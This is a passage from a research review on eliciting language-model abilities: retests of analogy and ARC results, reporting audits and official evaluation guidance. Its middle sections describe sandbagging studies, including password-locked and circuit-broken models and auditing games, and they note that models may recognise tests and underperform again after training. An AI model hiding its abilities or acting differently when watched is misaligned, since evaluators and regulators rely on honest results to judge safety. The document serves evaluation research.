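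In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) blamed the poor results on counting instead. They used an alphabet that begins "x y l k w b f z t n j r". If "x y l k" changes to "x y l w", then "z t n j" should change to "z t n r". They argue that a model has to find each letter's position in the list to solve such a problem, and that language models count badly. They gave GPT-4 a tool for writing and running code, which it used to look up the positions. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it had the tool, and significantly worse when it didn't.

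The tool isn't a prompt, and it wasn't the only difference between the two conditions. Webb and colleagues told plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, but let the version with the tool respond freely, and it typically wrote a long chain of thought. Written reasoning alone might therefore have produced some or all of the gain. Their main comparison didn't test this by letting GPT-4 reason in writing without the tool. They also gave the version with the tool only 120 problems, a sample small enough that a fairly large difference from human performance could go unnoticed. When it declined to answer a problem, they ran the problem again until it answered.

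Millière and Rathkopf think that counting can be a task demand for people and models alike. People also must keep track of how many steps to move, but this is easier for them because they can look back at the printed alphabet. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), a study of such alphabets, reports that GPT models could generally name the letter before or after a given one. This weakens the counting explanation, because the models seem to have been able to make the single-step move that many of the problems require, even if longer moves gave them trouble.

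Newer models have made the dispute largely outdated. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on Webb and colleagues' problems and mentions no code tool. GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting solved 99.2% of the problems that move one step along the alphabet and 97.3% of those that move two. At its low setting it solved 89.3% of the one-step problems, so more reasoning helped. GLM-5.3 solved 58.7% of the one-step problems and 29.5% of the two-step problems, while people in the earlier study had solved 51.5% of the two-step problems.

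These results show that a language model can solve the problems almost perfectly, but not what held GPT-4 back. They also include obvious candidates for a retest. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 62.7% over all six problem types but scored only 3% on two-step problems in which the model must repair a faulty sequence. It may have consistently applied a different rule to those problems. Webb and colleagues found that 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, and such answers would have been marked wrong by Long and colleagues, who accepted only exact matches with the expected answer.

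### Early claims about abstract reasoning

Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) made a broader claim in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*. They tested models on puzzles that require finding a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. One set came from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which is unrelated to the ARC science questions. Its puzzles show coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the researchers turned the grids into arrays of numbers. GPT-4 solved 11.9% of these puzzles.

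Gendron and colleagues retested GPT-4 on other sets of puzzles with a chain-of-thought prompt, and its score fell in seven of eight comparisons. On list-transformation puzzles, for instance, it dropped from 51.4% to 47.6%. They inferred that the quality of the prompt made little difference and that the models understood the tasks but couldn't reason through them. They suggested that language models of this kind lack fundamental properties needed for abstract reasoning.

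The researchers' own results are evidence against part of this. In one set of puzzles, the model has to work out which objects switch on a light. GPT-4 scored 27.2% when the researchers described the objects in sentences and 51.2% when they encoded them as numbers, so presentation clearly mattered. The expected score from guessing was 33%. More examples also helped, raising the best scores on the list puzzles to about 60%, though each extra example in these puzzles is also extra evidence about the hidden rule.

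Several failed retests make it more likely that GPT-4 lacked the ability, but they are much weaker evidence about later models. On ARC-AGI-2, a later and harder version of the grid puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues (2025) in *ARC-AGI-2*. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

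No new prompt for GPT-4 produced that result, so Gendron and colleagues may have been right about the model they tested, but they were wrong to extend the finding to language models in general. Even the newest model's score depends on the test conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with interactive environments, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

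## Experiments on models with a known hidden ability

When GPT-4 failed on scrambled alphabets, nobody could be certain whether it lacked the ability or the researchers hadn't found the right prompt. Researchers can remove this doubt by deliberately hiding an ability in a model. They know the ability is still there because they can bring it back at will, so they can count any prompting retest that doesn't reveal it as a miss. The share of retests that do reveal it gives an estimate of the detection rate d, for which the earlier calculations used only illustrative values.

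### Password-locked models

*Password-locked models*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed testing evaluations on models that "aren't trying". Greenblatt and colleagues then built such models by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples. The examples gave a strong model's answers to prompts that contained a password and a much weaker model's answers to all other prompts. The finished model does well when the prompt includes the password and otherwise imitates the weaker model. It has the ability, because the password brings it out, but testers who don't know the password see only the weak answers.

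The researchers locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving problems from MATH, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering MMLU questions. They also locked much smaller models on a toy task, which was to apply a chain of simple functions to four numbers. On MATH, the weak model also wrote out its working, so a locked model can produce a chain of thought and still get the answer wrong.

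For MMLU, Greenblatt and colleagues took an extra precaution because language models tend to continue a pattern, and a correctly answered question in the prompt might lead a locked model to answer the next one correctly too. They put one correct demonstration in the training prompts and trained the model to answer badly after it unless the password was present.

### Recovering the ability by fine-tuning

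Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to unlock the models without using the password, by fine-tuning them on correct answers, which changes the weights in a way that prompting does not. On tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that this is because long answers contain more information and are harder to memorise.

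A model can't learn to program from one solved problem, so the training must have brought out an ability it already had. It is often hard to tell whether fine-tuning an ordinary model has brought out an existing ability or added a new one, which is the question behind Donoway and colleagues' work. But the researchers already know how well a locked model does with the password.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, often left accuracy far below the level with the password, however many demonstrations the researchers used. They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers. It worked less well on MATH because the locked model there imitated such a weak model that it produced few correct answers to reward.

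Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, give a formula for the share of hidden performance that a method recovers. Applied to a prompting retest, it is:

R = (accuracy in the retest − locked accuracy) / (accuracy with the password − locked accuracy)

If a model scores 25% when locked, 90% with the password and 45% in the retest, R is 20/65, or 31%. If the retest doesn't change the locked score, R is 0. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions. Fine-tuning recovered an average of 90% to 103% of each model's hidden performance. Values above 100% mean the fine-tuned model did better than the locked model with its password.

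### Few-shot prompts on locked models

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several ways of bringing out hidden abilities. According to Le and colleagues, Hofstätter's team found that both prompting and fine-tuning could work, but only fine-tuning worked when the hidden ability was writing code.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, ran few-shot prompts on Hofstätter and colleagues' models. These were a base and an instruction-tuned version of Mistral, each with two kinds of lock. One was an ordinary password lock. The other, called circuit-broken, had extra training that also changed the model's internal activity when the password was absent. The last column shows the best score that any method in the study reached:

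| Model | Five demonstrations in the prompt (%) | Fine-tuning, better of two methods (%) | Best of all methods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8 | 39.2 | 58.4 |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 51.4 | 21.5 | 52.7 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8 | 58.4 | 60.8 |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 28.1 | 34.0 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, a few-shot prompt with five demonstrations did almost as well as the best method. Niyigaba and colleagues say that their training method, which scored about 52% on both models, recovered most of the hidden performance, so the few-shot prompt must have recovered most of it too.

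The few-shot prompt did much worse on the circuit-broken base model, scoring 26.8%. Writing the start of the model's reply for it gave a score of 60.8%, so the model could reach at least that. Even if its locked score was zero, the few-shot prompt recovered at most 44% (26.8/60.8) of the hidden performance. The same calculation gives at most 72% for the instruction-tuned version.

The poor fine-tuning results on the password-locked models seem to contradict Le and colleagues. The amount of training data probably explains the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main fine-tuning comparison, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning doesn't always work on circuit-broken models either. It recovered at most 19% on the ones that Le and colleagues built themselves.

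### Few-shot prompts on models told to underperform

Niyigaba and colleagues also hid abilities without any training, by giving four ordinary models a prompt that told them to answer incorrectly. They then added five correct demonstrations. For comparison, they fine-tuned the models on four demonstrations (for Llama, with a lighter method that trains fewer parameters). These are the results on MMLU:

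| Model | Told to underperform (%) | With five demonstrations (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Best of all methods (%) | Share recovered by demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 73.0 | 63.6 | 76.5 | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 20.0 | 74.5 | 76.8 | 6% |
| Mistral 24B | 24.3 | 15.6 | 68.1 | 71.4 | None |

The shares in the last column are calculated using the best score as the model's full ability. They are probably slightly too high, since the models may score even higher than that when nobody tells them to fail.

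Few-shot prompts recovered nearly all of Qwen's hidden ability but lowered Mistral's score. Fine-tuning did better on three of the four models, though its results for Qwen varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 points over five runs. Someone who had tried few-shot prompts only on Llama or Mistral could easily have concluded that the model didn't know the material.

Like some of the inverse scaling results, Mistral's ARC-Challenge score was below chance. It scored 6.4% after five correct demonstrations, while guessing would give roughly 25%, so it was probably recognising the right answers and avoiding them.

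### A blind test of prompting

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models had a hidden ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which were sandbagging, or concealing what they could do, and asked another team to find out which ones. One of the two, Cedar, was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated a model with 8 billion parameters unless it received a password. The password raised its score from 75% to 90% on BIG-Bench Hard and from 31% to 58% on a set of computer security puzzles.

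The testers first relied mainly on reading the models' outputs and on prompting. They tried few-shot prompts and 16 others, including religious texts and appeals to try harder. Cedar gained less from these prompts than two models that weren't hiding anything. The testers classified only one of the five models correctly, and Cedar was the only one they recommended deploying.

The few-shot prompts failed partly because Cedar's builders had included few-shot prompts in its training. They did this because earlier locked models had improved a lot when given demonstrations. A detection rate therefore depends on both the prompt and whether the lock's builder expected that kind of retest.

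When the testers could fine-tune the models, training Cedar on a single correct transcript for a task raised its score above the one it got with the password. In post-game analysis, the same method also worked on Oak, the other sandbagging model. It added about 35 points on the security puzzles, compared with 13 from the password, so some of the gain probably came from new learning.

The game also produced false alarms. Maple, a model with no lock, won or drew 5% of its tic-tac-toe games, but 48% after the testers put one successful game in its prompt. They took this as strong evidence of sandbagging. The example had helped Maple use the game's software correctly. The opponent also always played the same way, so Maple could succeed by copying the moves. Across all models and tasks, Taylor and colleagues found that the gains from prompting did not differ significantly between cases where a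 model was sandbagging and cases where it wasn't. The gains became informative only when they compared each model with the original its builders had made it from, which an outside tester normally can't do.

### An estimated detection rate

Suppose a retest succeeds if it recovers at least half of the hidden performance. In Niyigaba and colleagues' experiments, retesting with five demonstrations succeeded on both password-locked models and on one of the four models told to underperform. It failed on the circuit-broken base model, and the result for the instruction-tuned version depends on that version's locked score. The retest therefore succeeded on three or four of the eight models, a detection rate of about 40% to 50%.

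If a researcher is 50% confident that a model has an ability, and the model fails a retest with this detection rate, that confidence should fall to between 33% and 38%, assuming that a model without the ability never passes. For a model like Cedar, whose developers anticipated few-shot prompts when training it, the detection rate may be close to zero, and a failure would hardly change the researcher's confidence.

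The figure comes from only eight models, so the true rate for models of this kind could be anywhere from about 10% to 85%. It also covers only few-shot prompts on multiple-choice questions. Hofstätter and colleagues' results suggest a lower rate for writing code, and a chain-of-thought prompt could do better or worse than a few-shot prompt.

### Whether a trained lock resembles a natural failure

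These rates may not apply to ordinary models, which usually fail for other reasons. A locked model can follow a simple rule, such as giving weak answers whenever the password is missing. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that natural causes of failure may depend on context in much more complicated ways. They also trained their models to do the task especially well with the password, which may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to recover. They made no special effort to make the locks resist prompting, so they warn that their models "seem like a poor fit" for testing prompts.

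Some locks are fragile. Fabien Roger, who worked with Greenblatt on these models, describes a preliminary result in which training a locked model on two poor answers from a weak model improved the locked model's performance. If natural obstacles are harder to remove than these locks, the estimated detection rate is too high.

It could also be too low, because nobody trains ordinary models to ignore demonstrations. Worked examples removed most of Gemma-2-9B's trouble with MMLU, for instance.

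Two experiments partly answer the objection. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models on the toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning, though the amount was still small. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with no fixed password, to make a model answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Its score fell from 85% to 4% when the prompt contained such a cue. In models from three families, the same kind of small edit to internal activity that undid password locks recovered 95% to 101% of the hidden performance. When the researchers trained models to underperform in free text instead, the edit failed in three of four usable runs.

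Both results make it less likely that the findings depend on how the researchers installed the lock. They don't show that natural failures work the same way, because the researchers still trained all of these models to fail. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested natural failures.

However, researchers can't easily estimate a detection rate from natural cases. They learned that language models could handle nested sentences only after a prompt had worked. If no prompt had worked, they still wouldn't know whether the models had the ability, so they couldn't count the case as a miss. Locked models are artificial, but they are useful because researchers know the ability is present. Experiments on them show that a few-shot retest can miss such an ability, even if the exact rate doesn't carry over to natural cases.

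Taylor and colleagues also cite evidence that leading models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which weakens the usual assumption that a model is trying. Ryd and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, reliably recovered hidden performance by combining fine-tuning on demonstrations with reinforcement learning. But according to a summary from the research programme MATS, the method depends on the model being unable to tell training from real use. A model that can tell them apart may do well in training and underperform again afterwards.

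## Audits and official practice: what evaluators report and require

Readers can judge a low score only if the researchers describe how they ran the test, and most papers leave out some of the necessary details. Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities face stricter demands, because a low score may help persuade a company or a government that a model is safe to release.

### How 18,574 papers describe their tests

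Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited papers that test named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They searched OpenAlex, a research database, for terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT" in papers published from January 2022 to April 2026. Of the 112,303 records they found, 18,574 met their criteria. They used a language model, DeepSeek's V4-Flash, to read and code every title and abstract. It also read the full text of the 4,766 papers for which they could get a usable copy.

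They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI as a category, as in "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", instead of about the models tested. DeepSeek's model flagged only about 42%, but two people had coded a sample of 231 papers, and a comparison showed that it caught about 76% of such abstracts and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. If s is the true share, then

0.76s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.42

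which gives s ≈ 0.52. Gringras and Salahshoor used a more elaborate version of this correction. The result depends on whose judgement counts as correct: one coder's labels alone would give 50.2%, and the other's 58.6%. A general conclusion may also be reasonable if the researchers tested many strong models, and the coding doesn't separate those papers from papers that tested one weak model.

The full texts often lack the details needed to interpret a score:

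| Detail given in the full text | Share of papers to which it applies (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9 |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2 |
| Date of the test | 18.4 |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6 |
| All the settings that apply | 1.2 |

The second row covers 524 papers on models that can reason before answering, and 111 of them gave the setting. Without the setting, a reader can't tell whether a chain-of-thought retest might have added 20 points or almost nothing. The first row looks much better, but it counts any paper that describes its prompting at all. An earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite, found that only 49.1% of 159 medical papers in leading journals gave the exact prompt. Even an exact zero-shot prompt doesn't show whether the model wrote out its reasoning unasked.

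The audit's researchers estimate that their search found about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas they checked. The full texts are also not a random sample, with medicine and education overrepresented.

### What the audit cannot show

Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, so they can say that a paper omitted the reasoning setting, but not that its conclusion would change with reasoning on. They also recorded whether researchers described their prompts, but didn't assess the prompts' quality.

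The same limit applies to their finding about old models. They measured each paper's best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and compared it with the best model available at the time of the test. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers gave no test date, so the researchers usually assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

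If weak models caused many negative findings, papers with negative conclusions should tend to use models further from the frontier than papers with positive ones. The audit found no clear difference (−0.29 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.20). The comparison covers only which models the researchers chose, so it can't show whether poor prompting caused the negative findings.

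Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how far a score might fall. They start from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and apply nine downgrades, including removing reasoning and tools, to reach 9.9%. Only three of the downgrades use measured results from that benchmark, and all three also switch to an older model. The other six are estimates from the nearest published comparisons. The 9.9% is therefore a guess at what a poorly run test would produce, and weak evidence of how much settings alone can lower a score.

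### A checklist for papers

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI. Three items form its core, and they suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it fails any of them:

- the exact version of the model
- whether the paper is about the best available AI, a model in ordinary use or one product tier, with a model that fits that description
- whether reasoning was on, for models that have the option

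They estimate this would take about two sentences in most papers. The remaining items include the test date, tools, prompting strategy, sampling settings and number of runs per question. They haven't completely settled the core, because the checklist's separate specification uses the model version and test date as its grounds for rejection.

Neither version of the checklist's core includes prompting strategy, so a paper could pass without giving its prompts. This omission is serious when the paper claims that a model can't do something, because a reader would need the exact wording, any demonstrations and the scoring rule to try the obvious retests. The checklist also only requires disclosure, so a researcher can meet it after trying a single prompt.

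### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

A comparison from December 2023 shows why the prompting style belongs beside the score. In *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on the models of that name, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.04% on MMLU. This was just above the 89.8% estimated for human experts and well above the previous best result, GPT-4's 86.4%. The two models' headline scores came from different prompting styles. Google also gave both models' scores under each style:

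| Prompting style | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five demonstrations | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| Chain-of-thought with 32 samples | 90.04 | 87.29 |

On MMLU, GPT-4 led Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points with five demonstrations, and Gemini Ultra led by about the same amount with chain-of-thought prompts. MMLU has roughly 14,000 questions, so neither lead is likely to be due to chance.

In the second method, the model wrote several chains of thought for each question, and if enough of them agreed on an answer, that answer counted. Otherwise the program used the model's direct answer. Google set the required level of agreement on separate validation questions. Gemini Ultra's gain of 6.3 points therefore came from the combination of written reasoning, repeated sampling and a tuned voting rule.

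The second row is more relevant to a claim about the best score each model can reach, but Google chose the method used there because it gave Gemini Ultra its highest accuracy. GPT-4 gained only 0.9 points from that method and might have gained more from one chosen for GPT-4. Neither score in that row is the accuracy a person gets by asking a question once and reading the reply.

Google reported that its smaller Gemini Pro model outperformed models such as GPT-3.5. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent evaluation, reported that Gemini Pro scored slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU. Gemini Pro also chose option D far too often, which can lower a model's multiple-choice score even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly.

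### Official guidance on eliciting abilities

Government evaluators now treat elicitation as a series of experiments. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a checklist for the institute's staff. They set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study, and look for and fix glaring failures. They try every prompting technique that could help, including chain-of-thought, and record the attempts that didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat them. The other techniques on the institute's list are tools, choosing the best of several answers, and agent software, which lets a model work in repeated steps and act on the results.

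The institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In July 2026 the network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. The guide builds on a voluntary draft from NIST, the US standards agency, which announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The network advises evaluators to score every model by the same rules but allows them to adapt the prompts to each model when they want to know what it is capable of. It explains that a prompt that works badly on a model "tells you little about what that model could do if prompted appropriately".

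The network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets to guard against prompts that score well by chance. Evaluators use two to five questions to explore, 70% to 80% of the total to tune the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. The network calls tuning on the final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

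The proportions are a rule of thumb and can leave too few questions for a retest. With a 500-question benchmark, they would leave only 100 to 150 for the final comparison. The network notes that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than its percentage, so an evaluator with a few hundred questions might do better to tune on fewer than the proportions suggest.

Much of the other advice concerns failures that a new prompt may not fix. Evaluators should read the outputs of failed runs for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. They should report the reasoning setting and whether safeguards were on, and compare early results with the developer's published scores, since a provider may be running a degraded copy of the model. Jia and Mu noticed through such a comparison that their small reasoning model was getting less than half its published score on GSM8K.

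The document doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so an evaluator who follows all of it will have a better-supported low score but no rule for when to conclude that the model lacks the ability.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, suggests in its example protocol that evaluators add a safety margin to the measured result to allow for what they missed (METR, 2024). The developer may improve the model's performance before the next round of tests, and so may outsiders, especially if they steal the weights. METR also warns in its guide that evaluators can overestimate a model if they wrongly dismiss some of its failures as spurious, meaning caused by something other than a lack of ability.

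### Measured gains beyond prompting

METR has published one of the few measurements that compare prompting with other methods. METR used 195 tasks, such as building a simple web server, fixing a faulty computer and answering research questions. The models worked as agents, running commands and reading the results.

| Model and set-up | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, few-shot prompt, simple agent software | 5 ± 2 |
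| GPT-4 after OpenAI's further training (June 2023), simple agent software | 30 ± 6 |
| The same trained model with METR's best agent software | 38 ± 6 |

OpenAI's further training added 26 points before rounding, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 with the best software. METR's own improvements added 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. They included better prompts, more tools, and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. METR changed the prompts and tools at the same time, so the effect of prompting alone is unknown.

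A few-shot prompt was a poor substitute for training here, though METR had spent only a day or two on it and thinks a better one would probably have narrowed the gap. The training may have taught GPT-4 new skills as well as bringing out old ones. METR's results are somewhat reassuring about models that have already been trained well, since considerable further effort produced only a modest gain. But METR expected substantial room for improvement to remain, and these models are now more than three years old.

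Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* gives a larger estimate. It found that some improvements made after the main training were worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation, at less than 1% of the cost. The AI Security Institute gives the same range when it explains why elicitation matters. This range covers several kinds of improvement, so it is not an estimate of what a new prompt will add.

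Repeated sampling can raise a score without any change to the prompt. A model that solves a hacking challenge on 10% of independent attempts has a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of solving it at least once in 12 attempts. This is a realistic measure of the threat because an attacker can see whether an attack has worked and try again. The same measure would be worthless for a four-option question, because random guessing would include the right answer within 12 attempts 97% of the time.

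### The European Union's code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes elicitation a formal commitment. The code is voluntary, as the Georgetown research centre CSET notes, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later.

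According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, which must minimise the risks of underestimating a model and of the model deceiving its testers. The methods must also match what likely misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Examples include prompt engineering, tools, agent software, fine-tuning and more computation at test time.

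A company that had tried only a few-shot and a chain-of-thought prompt could hardly call that state of the art. The required effort also depends on access, because it has to match the effort of likely misusers. If outsiders can download a model's weights, they can fine-tune it, and in the experiments on locked models, fine-tuning often recovered abilities that few-shot prompts did not. For such a model, a low score from prompting alone is poor evidence of what outsiders could achieve.

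### What the laboratories report

The Future of Life Institute also compared what eight companies had disclosed about models that were current in late 2025. Three of them described their elicitation methods:

| Method | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Weapons tests, with prompts revised after failures | Used, but tests not specified | Weapons and hacking tests |
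| Tools | Weapons and hacking tests | Hacking tests | Hacking tests |
| Agent software | Weapons and hacking tests | Used, but tests not specified | Hacking, AI research and deception tests |
| Repeated attempts | 5 on virology questions | 12 on hacking challenges | 10 to 50 on hacking tests |
| Version trained not to refuse | Weapons tests | Used, but tests not specified | Not listed |

"Weapons tests" here covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Those companies may have used such methods without reporting them.

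The comparison does not list few-shot prompts by name. It lists chain-of-thought as one part of Google DeepMind's agent software, and Anthropic reported using its model's extended thinking mode. Instead of the classic retest, these laboratories mostly increase the model's reasoning and have staff rewrite prompts after studying what went wrong. The comparison doesn't give the number of points each method added, so an outside reader can't tell which ones mattered.

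The last row of the table covers refusals, which can prevent any prompting style from eliciting a capability. Anthropic therefore tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the released model refused to run a harmful influence campaign, and that the helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run one on its own. The second result is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability, although it doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version for the same kind of test on Claude Mythos 5.1.

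*RSP Evaluations*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the version of Anthropic's safety policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds for dangerous abilities and more on an overall assessment of risk. Less therefore depends on a single result. When a model fails a test, evaluators can consider how hard they tried to elicit the ability, without having to declare that the model lacks it.
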